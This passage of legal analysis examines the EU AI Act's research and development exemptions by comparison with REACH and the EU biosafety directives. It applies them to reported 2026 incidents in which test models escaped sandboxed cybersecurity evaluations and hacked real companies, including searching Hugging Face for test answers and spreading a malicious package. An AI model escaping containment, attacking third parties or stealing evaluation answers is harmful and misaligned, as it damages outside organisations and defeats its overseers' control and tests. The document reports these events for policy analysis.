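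REACH requires companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. It defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or chemical research that takes place "under controlled conditions" and involves less than one tonne a year. That amount is below the registration threshold, and REACH also exempts this research from its restrictions on dangerous substances. According to the agency's 2017 guidance, which Pistillo quotes, conditions are controlled if there are measures to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment, such as collecting the waste and allowing only qualified people to handle the substance.

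Under REACH, the other kind is "product and process orientated" research, meaning scientific development connected with a product or with the further development of a substance. According to the guidance, this includes trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. Quantities can be far above a tonne. Article 9 of REACH exempts such research from registration for five years, but the company must first notify the agency, estimate the quantity and list the customers taking part. The agency may impose conditions, such as keeping the substance from the general public. It may also extend the exemption if the research programme justifies more time.

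Suppose a company invents a substance that makes plastic more flexible. Its chemists make 300 kilograms a year under controlled conditions in a laboratory, which is scientific research. The company then makes 40 tonnes a year in a pilot plant to work out how to manufacture the substance cheaply. For the pilot production, it must notify the agency, and after five years it must register the substance, obtain an extension or stop.

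The AI Act has nothing like this timetable. Apart from the disputed duty to notify the Commission of very large training runs, a company can carry out product-oriented AI research indefinitely without telling anyone, if it neither supplies the system nor puts it into service. A five-year limit would have directly addressed the claim that a system is permanently in development.

### Three AI systems under the test

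Pistillo takes two criteria from REACH, scale and purpose. Scientific AI research would take place at laboratory scale and under controlled conditions. It would not aim to improve the company's AI capabilities, its products or how it trains them.

REACH supports the purpose criterion less strongly than the scale criterion. The chemists in the example hope to sell their substance, yet their 300 kilograms still count as scientific research because the definition does not mention motive. For AI, the purpose criterion rests mainly on recital 25, which uses the phrase "product-oriented".

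The table applies both criteria to three systems that a company might use internally.

| System | Scale | Purpose | Exempt under Article 2(6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model that researchers train to show a failure | Laboratory | To find out whether the failure can occur | Probably |
| A small model for studying how neural networks compute | Laboratory | To understand the computation | Probably |
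| A system that designs and tests the company's next model | Large, with access to the company's code and computing power | To produce a better model for sale | Probably not |

AI researchers call the first a "model organism", a term from biology. One of Pistillo's examples is a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a hidden "backdoor" behaviour, gave them safety training and found that the behaviour persisted. A company has no reason to sell such a model. The model's purpose becomes harder to classify if the company also uses it to choose the safety training for its next product.

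The second example comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes. OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to that of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and forced most of their weights to zero to make the remaining computation easier to follow. Pistillo considers such work scientific because it often has no immediate use in products. That reasoning would not apply to a version that the company used to monitor a commercial chatbot.

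The third system can meet most of the conditions in Article 2(6), since the company may have built it specifically for research and may use it for nothing else. But it does not meet the condition that the research be scientific. Pistillo's examples of product-oriented research include training methods that patch vulnerabilities in current systems and better use of the chips that run them. Designing the next commercial model is at least as close to a product. The system may also need information about the company's security and oversight mechanisms and large amounts of computing power, which would make it more like a production facility than laboratory equipment.

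The third system also shows a limit of the comparison with REACH. REACH regulates the substance under study, and in the first two cases the model is likewise what the researchers are studying. The third system is a tool for researching something else. A chemist's robot is not exempt from machinery law just because the chemical it handles is exempt from registration. Article 2(6) does cover tools, so a court could not rely on REACH alone.

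Pistillo mentions a narrower reading, under which "scientific research" in Article 2(6) does not include research on AI. None of the three systems would then qualify for the exclusion, though a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies still would. But this reading is hard to reconcile with recital 25, which refers to "scientific research and development activity on AI systems or models".

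### Large experiments and useful results

Scientific research can be very large without being product development. One example is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The ATLAS collaboration's paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson there had around 3,000 authors. Pistillo cites the collider and the Human Brain Project, and expects advanced AI to support research on a similar scale. He adds that the EU's data protection regulation does not mention scale in its description of scientific research. Under the regulation, the term should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development and privately funded research.

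The objection works against a limit on size, but not against the requirement of controlled conditions. A particle collider is very large but tightly controlled. For a model, the equivalent of the chemicals agency's measures might be to restrict access to a few trained staff, cut the model off from other systems and delete the weights afterwards. An inspector could check each of these. But nobody has proposed a convincing equivalent of the limit of one tonne a year. Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how many people a model can affect.

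It is harder to show that a system's only purpose is scientific research, because basic research often turns out to be useful and AI companies can apply a result quickly. Pistillo imagines an AI system that devises and tests a new way for models to learn, which its developer then uses as the basis for its next generation of models. Work that looked like science at the start would look, a year later, like the first stage of product development.

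Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model that turns out to be commercially valuable loses its exemption retroactively. It probably should not. Article 2(6) refers to the purpose for which a system was developed and put into service, and a later discovery does not change that purpose. If a company starts selling the system, the exemption ends then. If it only uses the published findings to build something else, the new product has to comply when the company supplies it, and the research system can remain exempt. This answer works less well when the same company does the research and builds the product, because it may have planned the product from the start. Evidence from the time, such as who paid for the project and which team received the results, would be more reliable than a statement of purpose that the company wrote after an authority asked for one.

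### Too wide and too narrow

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, asked in the title of a 2023 paper whether the draft AI Act's research exemption was a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", the use of gaps in the law to avoid stricter rules. According to Aalborg University's seminar announcement *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she argued that the draft did not recognise how complex research had become, with several disciplines and both public and private bodies working together.

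Meszaros and colleagues describe a version of this worry in which a company develops a model under the label of science and later moves it into a commercial product, avoiding the early costs of compliance. The company would gain little from the label before release, because the development exemption already covers commercial work, and the product must still comply on release. The label helps much more with a system that is already in use and that the company never intends to sell.

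Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, worry that an organisation might run a harmful system in its internal processes and call it research, "if only to see what the results would be". They mention risk-assessment models used to decide whom to investigate. Under the wording of Article 2(6), the organisation would lose the exemption as soon as it opened a real investigation because of a score, since the system would then have a second purpose. But the people under investigation may never learn that the system exists, and the organisation does not have to tell an authority that it is relying on the exemption.

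Other critics think the exemption protects too little. According to the University of Tübingen, Michèle Finck's article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) concludes that the exemption may not give researchers the safe space that legislators intended, and calls for clearer guidance. Kostov (2026) considers it remarkable that a law can exclude scientific research completely and still seem to protect scientific freedom too little. On this view, the problem is the words "sole purpose", which separate pure science from research with a product in view. Many researchers cannot separate the two. Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders require a commercial partner even for projects with no obvious application.

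Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, blame an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research. The Act does not quite draw that distinction, since its development exemption covers commercial research and Article 2(6) does not depend on who carries out the work. Wernick and Meding report that some commentators would, in certain circumstances, count research by a corporate unit such as Google Health as scientific.

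Wernick and Meding are more worried about publication. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, and researchers usually do so on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The exemption in Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and offering a system as a free download can count as placing it on the market. On their reading, a laboratory is exempt while it keeps its system to itself or gives it directly to a collaborator, but may lose the exemption by publishing the system.

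A doctoral student who studies bias in recruitment and puts a working CV-ranking program online with her paper might become the provider of a high-risk system. She would then have to manage its risks and keep its documentation up to date long after presenting the paper. Fines for breaching the duties for high-risk systems can reach €15 million. Wernick and Meding wrote before the EU postponed those duties to December 2027.

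She has two good defences. Article 2(6) excludes the systems it describes from the whole Act, which suggests that publishing such a system for other researchers does not bring it back in, and Meszaros and colleagues assume this when they treat a system placed on the market solely for research as exempt. But anyone can download the program and use it to reject real applicants. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argue in an earlier paper, which Pistillo cites, that this probably gives a public release more than one purpose.

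Her other defence is that she did not supply the program "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Blue Guide, this depends on factors such as how regularly and with what intentions someone supplies products, and occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count as commercial. Wernick and Meding reject the defence because they think the Act treats professional activity in general as commercial. They probably overstate the risk for a student who uploads one program. The defence would be much weaker for a company laboratory that regularly publishes models under the company's name.

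They also argue that the research exemptions do not cover practices the Act bans, so even in-house research on some forms of emotion recognition could be unlawful. This is difficult to accept for Article 2(6), because if the Act does not apply to a system, its bans do not apply either.

As a precaution, Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish a model without the interface that would make it a system, because the high-risk duties apply only to systems. They also advise researchers to restrict the model to scientific use and to require anyone who downloads it to agree that other uses change its intended purpose. They concede that this works poorly for general-purpose models, which are subject to separate duties, and say that nobody should use such disclaimers to release a commercial product.

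Both groups' criticisms arise because the test depends on the developer's own account of its purpose. An academic with an industrial partner cannot be sure that her purpose is purely scientific, while a company willing to exaggerate can claim the exemption without anyone checking. Making "sole purpose" stricter would make the exemption harder for the company to abuse but also harder for the academic to rely on, while relaxing it would make both easier.

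Guidance could settle some of the uncertainty, such as whether publication ends the exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (January 2026) reported that stakeholders wanted more detail on how to use the research exemptions, particularly in pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. Meszaros and colleagues also suggest transparency requirements for research projects with private partners. A short notification like the one in REACH could give the researcher a record of her purpose from the start and let the authority know that the system exists. The Commission could not introduce such a duty through guidance, so the legislature would have to amend the Act.

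## The 2026 escapes from test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Some of these models were already available to customers, while others had never been released outside the company. The European Commission now has to decide whether the AI Act applied to any of the tests.

### What the two companies disclosed

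OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software, and had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out. They then searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

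At first OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, calls the prototype Internal Model 1 and attributes most of the break-in to it. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

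The August account also shows that OpenAI had some warning. Models first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during a training run, and an internal team noticed such access that month. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp how serious the problem was. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 11 July the models were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

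Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, that in six of them a model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

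According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google reported a similar incident in September, in which one of its Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

### Which models were already released

The development exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, so the release status of each model matters.

| Model | What it did | Release status |
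|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Repeated one attack on Hugging Face and copied private data | Released |
| Internal Model 1 (OpenAI) | Carried out most of the break-in | Never released |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Entered one organisation's systems in four runs and reached a database of live data | Released on 16 April |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from one of them | Probably supplied to customers by late July |
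| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real | Not released |

The table takes GPT-5.6 Sol's release status from Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), which contrasts it with the model that OpenAI had not released. Mythos 5's status is less certain. Anthropic had published a system card for it by 30 July, which companies usually do when they release a model, but Anthropic's post gives no release date.

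The exact dates could matter for Opus 4.7, which went on the market on 16 April. Anthropic writes that the earliest incidents took place in April, but does not give the day or name the model involved. If Opus 4.7 entered the organisation's systems before 16 April, it was still under test and not yet on the market.

### The Commission's response

A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). At that point the Commission could ask the companies questions but could not compel them to answer, because the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began only on 2 August, a year after the duties themselves. An association of small technology companies called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains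 New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office then had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team.

The Commission first used the new powers in the last week of August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received formal requests for information. She did not name them. The requests covered three subjects:

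- how companies secure their models, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

On 9 October, the Commission's panel of independent scientific experts held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of models. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen told the panel that one of the security questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that, on the same day, she said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents.

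Virkkunen mentioned the requests again in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. That day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under investigation. According to Constantin, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December. Stanciuc writes that the Commission sent requests to the two companies in October, so these may be separate from the August requests. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

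### What the Commission can do

The Commission can use most of its powers without opening a formal investigation. If a company does not answer a request for information, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to reply, Euractiv explains.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission may demand every level of access that the company's employees have, including to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model. It may also require the company to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing.

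Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes this as a power to evaluate models before release. That is true only if the Act applies to unreleased models. If OpenAI's prototype is outside the Act, the Commission has no clear right to its weights, although it could still ask for enough information to check whether the exemption applies.

Once a model is on the market, the Commission can require its provider to reduce the risks, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. In urgent cases, if the Commission has made a preliminary finding of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. These measures would have little effect on a model that the company never meant to sell.

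The maximum fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. It must act within five years of the conduct, or within five years of the end of the conduct if it continued.

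OpenAI and Anthropic could object that all the incidents they disclosed in July took place before 2 August, when the power to fine model providers began to apply. The EU courts generally do not allow penalties that were not in force at the time of the conduct. The Commission could answer that it was fining the companies for inadequate risk management that continued into August. It would then need evidence about August, by which time both companies had changed their testing. Anthropic, for example, had stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. The objection would not prevent the Commission from requesting information or ordering changes.

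### Were the tests exempt?

Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. Article 2(8) supports them because it lists "testing" among the exempt activities. The clearest case is Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never placed on the market, so on a literal reading its exempt period never ended. OpenAI could also argue that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release.

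Another, more practical argument for this side is that companies would have less reason to test thoroughly if each test created legal risk. They run such tests to find out what a model can do before customers get it, and Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them. But a company with a duty to contain dangerous tests could still run them, and the Commission could take voluntary disclosure into account when setting a fine.

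The argument for exemption fails for a model that was already on the market, because Article 2(8) covers only testing "prior to" release. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol. The tested version had weaker safeguards than the public one, but on the Commission's reading both are the same model. The argument also fails for any tests of Opus 4.7 after 16 April.

On that reading, even Internal Model 1 might not be exempt. OpenAI writes that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was produced by reinforcement learning, which companies usually apply to a model they have already pre-trained. If the two models shared a pre-training run, the Commission would count the prototype as a later stage of a released model. The AI Office could settle this by asking OpenAI whether they did.

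The broad reading could also help companies. A company that built a 2026 model from the pre-training run behind a model released before August 2025 could claim the older model's compliance deadline of August 2027.

The other argument for coverage is that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies throughout a model's lifecycle. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act supports this view because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Article 55 is binding, unlike the recitals that refer to the lifecycle. But it applies only to providers of models within the Act's scope, so it does not by itself cover a model that no company ever placed on the market.

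The Commission may not have to decide whether the Act covers Internal Model 1, because OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol through the same kind of evaluation with reduced safeguards. A proper assessment of the risks of testing that model would have covered whether the test environment could contain it, which OpenAI had reason to doubt after the warning in May. The Commission could base a case solely on OpenAI's failure to assess those risks properly. But GPT-5.6 Sol did only a small part of the damage, which would probably reduce any fine.

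The Commission would also have to show that the risk was systemic, meaning that it could have a significant impact on the EU market and spread widely. The duty covers risks that might materialise as well as harm that has occurred, and the Commission lists cyber offence and loss of control among the systemic risks. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company, which ended within days, does not meet the standard for systemic risk, but it called the incident "unprecedented" and a "warning shot" for the world.

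### Planned tests in real-world conditions

The development exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The legislature wrote this exception for planned trials, though its wording might seem to include a model that attacks a real company.

In an ordinary case, a company might build software that ranks patients in an emergency department by how urgently they need care, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. After testing the software on old records, the company wants to try it for four months at a hospital in Ghent. The trial meets Article 3(57)'s definition of testing in real-world conditions because it is temporary, takes place outside the laboratory, uses the software for its intended purpose and is meant to gather data and verify conformity.

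The company must therefore send its testing plan to the Belgian market surveillance authority under Article 60 and register the trial in an EU database. It cannot treat the authority's silence as approval if national law requires express approval. A four-month trial is within the Act's time limit, and a company that wants an extension must explain why it needs one.

Before patients consent, the company has to tell them what the trial is for, how long it will last and how to ask the company to reverse or disregard a decision. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Unconscious patients cannot consent, so the nurses would have to assess them without the software.

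Qualified people must supervise the trial, and nurses must be able to disregard the software's ranking. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it to the authority and reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend the trial. The authority can inspect the trial without notice. If the software is also a medical device, the rules on clinical investigations apply too.

Even in a hospital, it can be hard to tell whether a test takes place in real-world conditions. Meszaros and colleagues discuss software that runs in "silent mode", processing live patient data without showing anyone the results. The company is testing the software for its intended purpose, so this could count as a real-world test even though it cannot affect anyone's treatment. A purely technical check, such as whether the software can connect to the hospital's network, probably does not count.

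### Does an unplanned escape fit the definition?

OpenAI's test meets part of the definition in Article 3(57). The model and the software it acted through formed an AI system, the test was temporary, and the system left the simulated environment when it reached Hugging Face.

The other conditions are harder to meet because they depend on what the company intended. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment. Breaking into a real company was not the system's intended purpose, and OpenAI did not let the models out to collect data or to verify that they complied with the Act. Article 60 is also hard to apply, because a company cannot submit a plan for an escape it does not expect, or ask for consent when it does not know who the victims will be.

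Anthropic's tests are slightly closer to the definition, because the environment was connected to the internet from the start, although Anthropic thought it was fully simulated. A court could hold that the actual conditions matter more than what the company believed. It would still have to find that Anthropic was testing the models for their intended purpose, with the aim of checking compliance.

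The Commission could ask a court to consider the purpose of the exception, which is to protect people outside the company. The literal reading has an odd result, because a company that carefully plans a trial with consenting patients has to follow many rules, while one that accidentally lets a model attack strangers remains exempt. But the definition is clear, and a court would be reluctant to stretch it in a case that could end in a fine.

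The argument would be stronger against a company whose engineers saw models reaching the internet and let the tests continue, because the company could no longer call the outside contact unplanned. OpenAI's internal team saw unauthorised internet access in May, but OpenAI tried to close the routes it knew about before resuming the evaluations in July. This looks more like poor risk management than a decision to test in the real world.

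Even if an escape did fit the definition of real-world testing, the company would only lose the exemption, and the Commission would still need to identify a duty that the company had breached. Article 60 contains duties for tests of high-risk systems, but a hacking agent in a security evaluation is not normally high-risk. The duties on general-purpose models would not apply to a prototype that the company never released.

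### Victims and test sites in the EU

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc. The answer is not obvious, because Hugging Face is American but has users worldwide, and Anthropic has not named the three organisations or said where the 15 systems that ran the malicious package were located.

If a released model was involved, the Commission does not strictly need a victim in the EU to act. The provider's duties apply because it supplies the model in the EU, wherever its offices and test servers are. A breach in Texas can show that the provider poorly assessed the risks of a model that is also available in France. A European victim would mainly help the Commission show that the risk affected the EU and that the breach was serious.

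The location of the tests and the victims matters more if the company never released the model, but it may still not be enough to make the Act apply. Suppose such a model escapes from a test in California and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Lyon. The Act covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and the hospital could argue that the attack was such an output. But nobody in the EU used it in the ordinary sense, and the company did not intend it to reach the EU. Even if a court accepted the hospital's argument, only the Act's rules on AI systems would apply, not its duties on general-purpose models.

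Running the test in Dublin would not clearly change the result. A closed security test does not normally use the system for its intended purpose, so it would not put the system into service. The hospital could still sue the company, and the police could investigate the break-in, because the development exemption does not affect liability or criminal law. But those laws would apply only after the attack, whereas the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is meant to make companies contain a model before it can cause an attack.

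## How the EU regulates laboratories that work with modified micro-organisms

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) regulates the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning any work with them behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. It covers bacteria, viruses and animal or plant cells in culture, but not whole plants or animals. A company needs written permission before it modifies a dangerous virus, even for its own research, whereas a company that trains a dangerous AI model for its own research may have no duties under the AI Act until it releases the model.

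The directive, which replaced one from 1990, has no general exemption for research or development. It applies from the first modification, whether a university wants to understand an organism or a company wants to sell it. Nobody has to decide when development ended, because a laboratory that alters the same strain every week for ten years is subject to the directive throughout.

### From risk assessment to inspection

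Whoever is responsible for the work, called the user, first assesses its risks. The user identifies the harmful properties of the original organism, the genetic material to be inserted and the vector that carries this material into the cell, then considers the scale of the work, the surroundings and any unusual procedures, such as infecting animals. The assessment puts the work in one of four classes, each with a matching level of containment. If in doubt, the user must apply the stricter measures unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for weaker ones.

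| Class | Risk | Before the work starts | Examples of laboratory measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | The user notifies the authority once, when it first uses the premises | Protective clothing, a steam steriliser on site |
| 2 | Low | The user also notifies the authority of the work. It may start at once in premises already cleared for class 2 or higher, and otherwise after 45 days if the authority does not object | Restricted access, treatment of waste to kill the organisms |
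| 3 | Moderate | The authority must consent in writing | A separate, sealable laboratory with filtered exhaust air |
| 4 | High | The authority must consent in writing | An airlock, filtered air in both directions, a shower and a complete change of clothing |

If a university in Utrecht opened a laboratory to modify the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, the work would probably be class 3. The authority would have 90 days to decide, or 45 days for later class 3 projects in the same laboratory, not counting time spent waiting for further information or consulting the public. It would check whether the university had chosen the right class and suitable containment, and it could change the class, attach conditions or limit how long the work may last.

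The university must review its assessment periodically, and immediately if the containment is no longer adequate or new knowledge casts doubt on the assessment. If it changes the work in a way that could significantly affect the risk, it must tell the authority, which can suspend or end the project. The authority also organises inspections.

If a failure of containment could seriously endanger people outside or the environment, work cannot begin until there is an emergency plan, and the authorities must publish information about the plan. The directive defines an accident as a significant, unintended release that could present a hazard, so a laboratory must report one even if nobody falls ill. It must immediately tell the authority what happened, which organisms escaped and in what quantity, and what it has done in response. The member state then alerts any other member states that could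 be affected and informs the Commission, which keeps a register of accidents.

Laboratories can ask the authority to keep commercially sensitive information confidential, but they cannot keep secret where the work takes place, its class, the containment measures or the foreseeable harmful effects.

### Field trials and sales

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) applies once a modified organism leaves containment, and it also covers plants and animals. Part B governs experimental and other non-market releases, and Part C governs placing on the market.

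A company that modifies a soil bacterium to break down spilled oil must follow the contained-use directive in the laboratory. To try the bacterium on a polluted field, it must apply under Part B of the deliberate-release directive to the authority of the country where the field is. The application includes an environmental risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority consults the public and has 90 days to reply, not counting certain pauses. The company may not start without written consent, and after the trial it must report what it learned about risks.

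The company needs a further consent under Part C to sell the bacterium to clean-up firms. The other member states and the Commission can object. The consent lasts at most ten years. Under the 2001 text, once consent was given, a member state could keep the product off its market only through a safeguard procedure.

The controls follow what the directive's preamble calls the "step by step" principle. A developer may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if the evaluation of earlier steps supports it. An organism intended for release cannot go on the market without satisfactory field tests.

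For high-risk systems, the AI Act's Article 60 procedure for real-world tests and its conformity assessment before supply roughly correspond to the last two gates. The Act has no general equivalent of the laboratory gate. The closest is the duty to notify the Commission of very large training runs, and companies can dispute whether that duty applies before release.

Under the 2001 directive, giving an organism to another laboratory solely for contained use does not count as placing it on the market, but the receiving laboratory must still contain it. The AI Act leaves unclear when sharing a system for research counts as supply.

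### Environmental powers and market powers

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The contained-use directive rests on the power to protect the environment, then in Article 175 of the EC Treaty and now in Article 192 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Environmental policy includes the protection of human health and must follow the principle of preventive action. The directive's preamble justifies EU rules on the ground that escaped micro-organisms may reproduce and spread to other member states, a reason that applies whether or not anything is sold.

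The EU's power to pass environmental laws does not suit AI research well. An escaped model could shut down a hospital in another country, but it would get there through computer networks, not through air, water or soil. Most of the AI Act, like product law generally, rests on Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market. A law on AI research would probably have to rest on it too.

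The leading case on the limits of this power concerns a 1998 directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany argued that the directive was really a health measure and that hardly any trade was at stake, telling the Court of Justice (2000) that well under 5% of magazines were exported to other member states. The Court annulled the directive. According to its press release, *The Court Annuls the Directive on the Advertising and Sponsorship of Tobacco* (2000), health may be a decisive factor in a law based on the internal market, but the law must actually help to remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. The ban on advertisements on hotel ashtrays and parasols, for example, did not help trade in those products.

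The Court added that a partial ban would have been possible. It gave the example of sports events, which were moving between countries because only some allowed tobacco sponsorship. AI research could move for similar reasons. If France required a permit for dangerous experiments and Ireland did not, companies might transfer the work to Dublin, while those that stayed in Paris would bear costs their competitors avoided. The Court treats differences in production costs as a more serious distortion than the small effects it found in advertising. In its 1991 *Titanium Dioxide* judgment, it had already accepted the internal market as the basis for rules on factory waste, which apply before a product reaches any customer.

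This argument works best for companies that sell AI products and use internal models to build them. It also requires that national laws differ or are likely to differ. Germany conceded in the tobacco case that the EU may act to prevent future obstacles to trade, but if guesswork about future national laws were enough to justify EU action, Article 114 would have almost no limits.

Research that never leads to a product is harder to regulate under Article 114. If a university trains a model, studies how it fails and deletes it, there may be no trade or competition to protect. The best precedent is Part B of the 2001 directive, which rests on the predecessor of Article 114 but expressly covers releases of modified organisms for purposes other than placing them on the market. According to the directive's preamble, releases at the research stage are usually a necessary step in developing new products.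 The legislature has therefore used its market powers before to regulate research as a stage on the way to market. A court could still distinguish the precedent, since Part B concerns organisms that have left the laboratory. Recital 1 of the AI Act also includes the "development" of AI systems in the framework that the Act is meant to create, although Article 2(8) exempts most development.

Scholars disagree about how far Article 114 extends. *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited* reads the tobacco judgment as requiring a positive effect on trade between member states, which would be hard to show for a permit for pure research. Engel (2025), in *Licence to Regulate*, describes Article 114 as the EU's default basis for digital legislation, chosen partly for pragmatic reasons and open to dispute. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly?*, an article on financial regulation, points out that the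 treaties give the EU no digital power, so it has to rely on other powers.

*The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) reads Article 114 more generously, arguing that the EU now uses it to build a regulated market that protects public interests, as well as to open markets. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, distinguishes two kinds of rule in the AI Act. Providers' duties mainly serve the free movement of AI products, while the duty of public bodies to assess effects on fundamental rights has a different rationale and lets member states go further. A containment duty might similarly be lawful as part of a law that mostly serves the market.

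It would be riskier to adopt such a duty as a separate law whose only stated aim was security. The Council's lawyers rejected police cooperation as a legal basis for the draft AI Act in 2022, partly because none of the draft's stated aims concerned public security, according to Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis is not justified*. They found that the draft followed "an internal market logic".

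The Court may soon say more about these limits. Hungary has asked it to annul the European Media Freedom Act. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, Hungary argues that the Act does not govern the economic side of media services and so cannot rest on Article 114. The case was still pending in January 2026, when the campaign group Liberties (2026) prepared observations on it.

Based on existing case law, Article 114 could probably support containment rules for companies that develop AI commercially, even for models they never release. It is doubtful whether the article could support the same rules for research with no connection to a market.

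### How well the comparison works for AI

Several authors use other dangerous technologies to argue for earlier oversight of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had paused some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed to resume them under graded containment. Decades of research followed without a documented public health incident, according to an article by Paul Berg, who helped organise the conference. This record shows that research can be productive under graded controls. It does not show how much the precautions contributed to safety, because the experiments may have been less dangerous than people feared.

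*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nuclear power and medicines as examples. US nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing. In both industries, regulators can see what is happening before release, when people understand the risks least.

Much of the contained-use procedure could apply to frontier AI with few changes. A developer could notify an authority of its premises and of each risky project, restrict staff and network access according to the danger, and wait for consent before starting the most dangerous work. Accident reporting would also carry over. Under a rule like the directive's, OpenAI might have had to report its models' unauthorised internet access in May 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

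The classes are harder to copy for AI. A biologist can start from existing lists that rank natural micro-organisms by the diseases they cause, how severe those diseases are and how easily they spread. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, a 2023 forum post by a self-described non-expert, suggests that similar summaries for particular AI models could guide their users. But a summary can only describe an existing model, and the authority would need to know a model's class before the developer trained it.

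Testing the finished model only partly solves this. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability test results are often a poor guide to what a general-purpose model will do in a particular setting. The directive was written for risks that were "not yet fully known" and requires stricter containment in case of doubt. Applied to AI, however, that rule might put nearly every new frontier model in the highest class.

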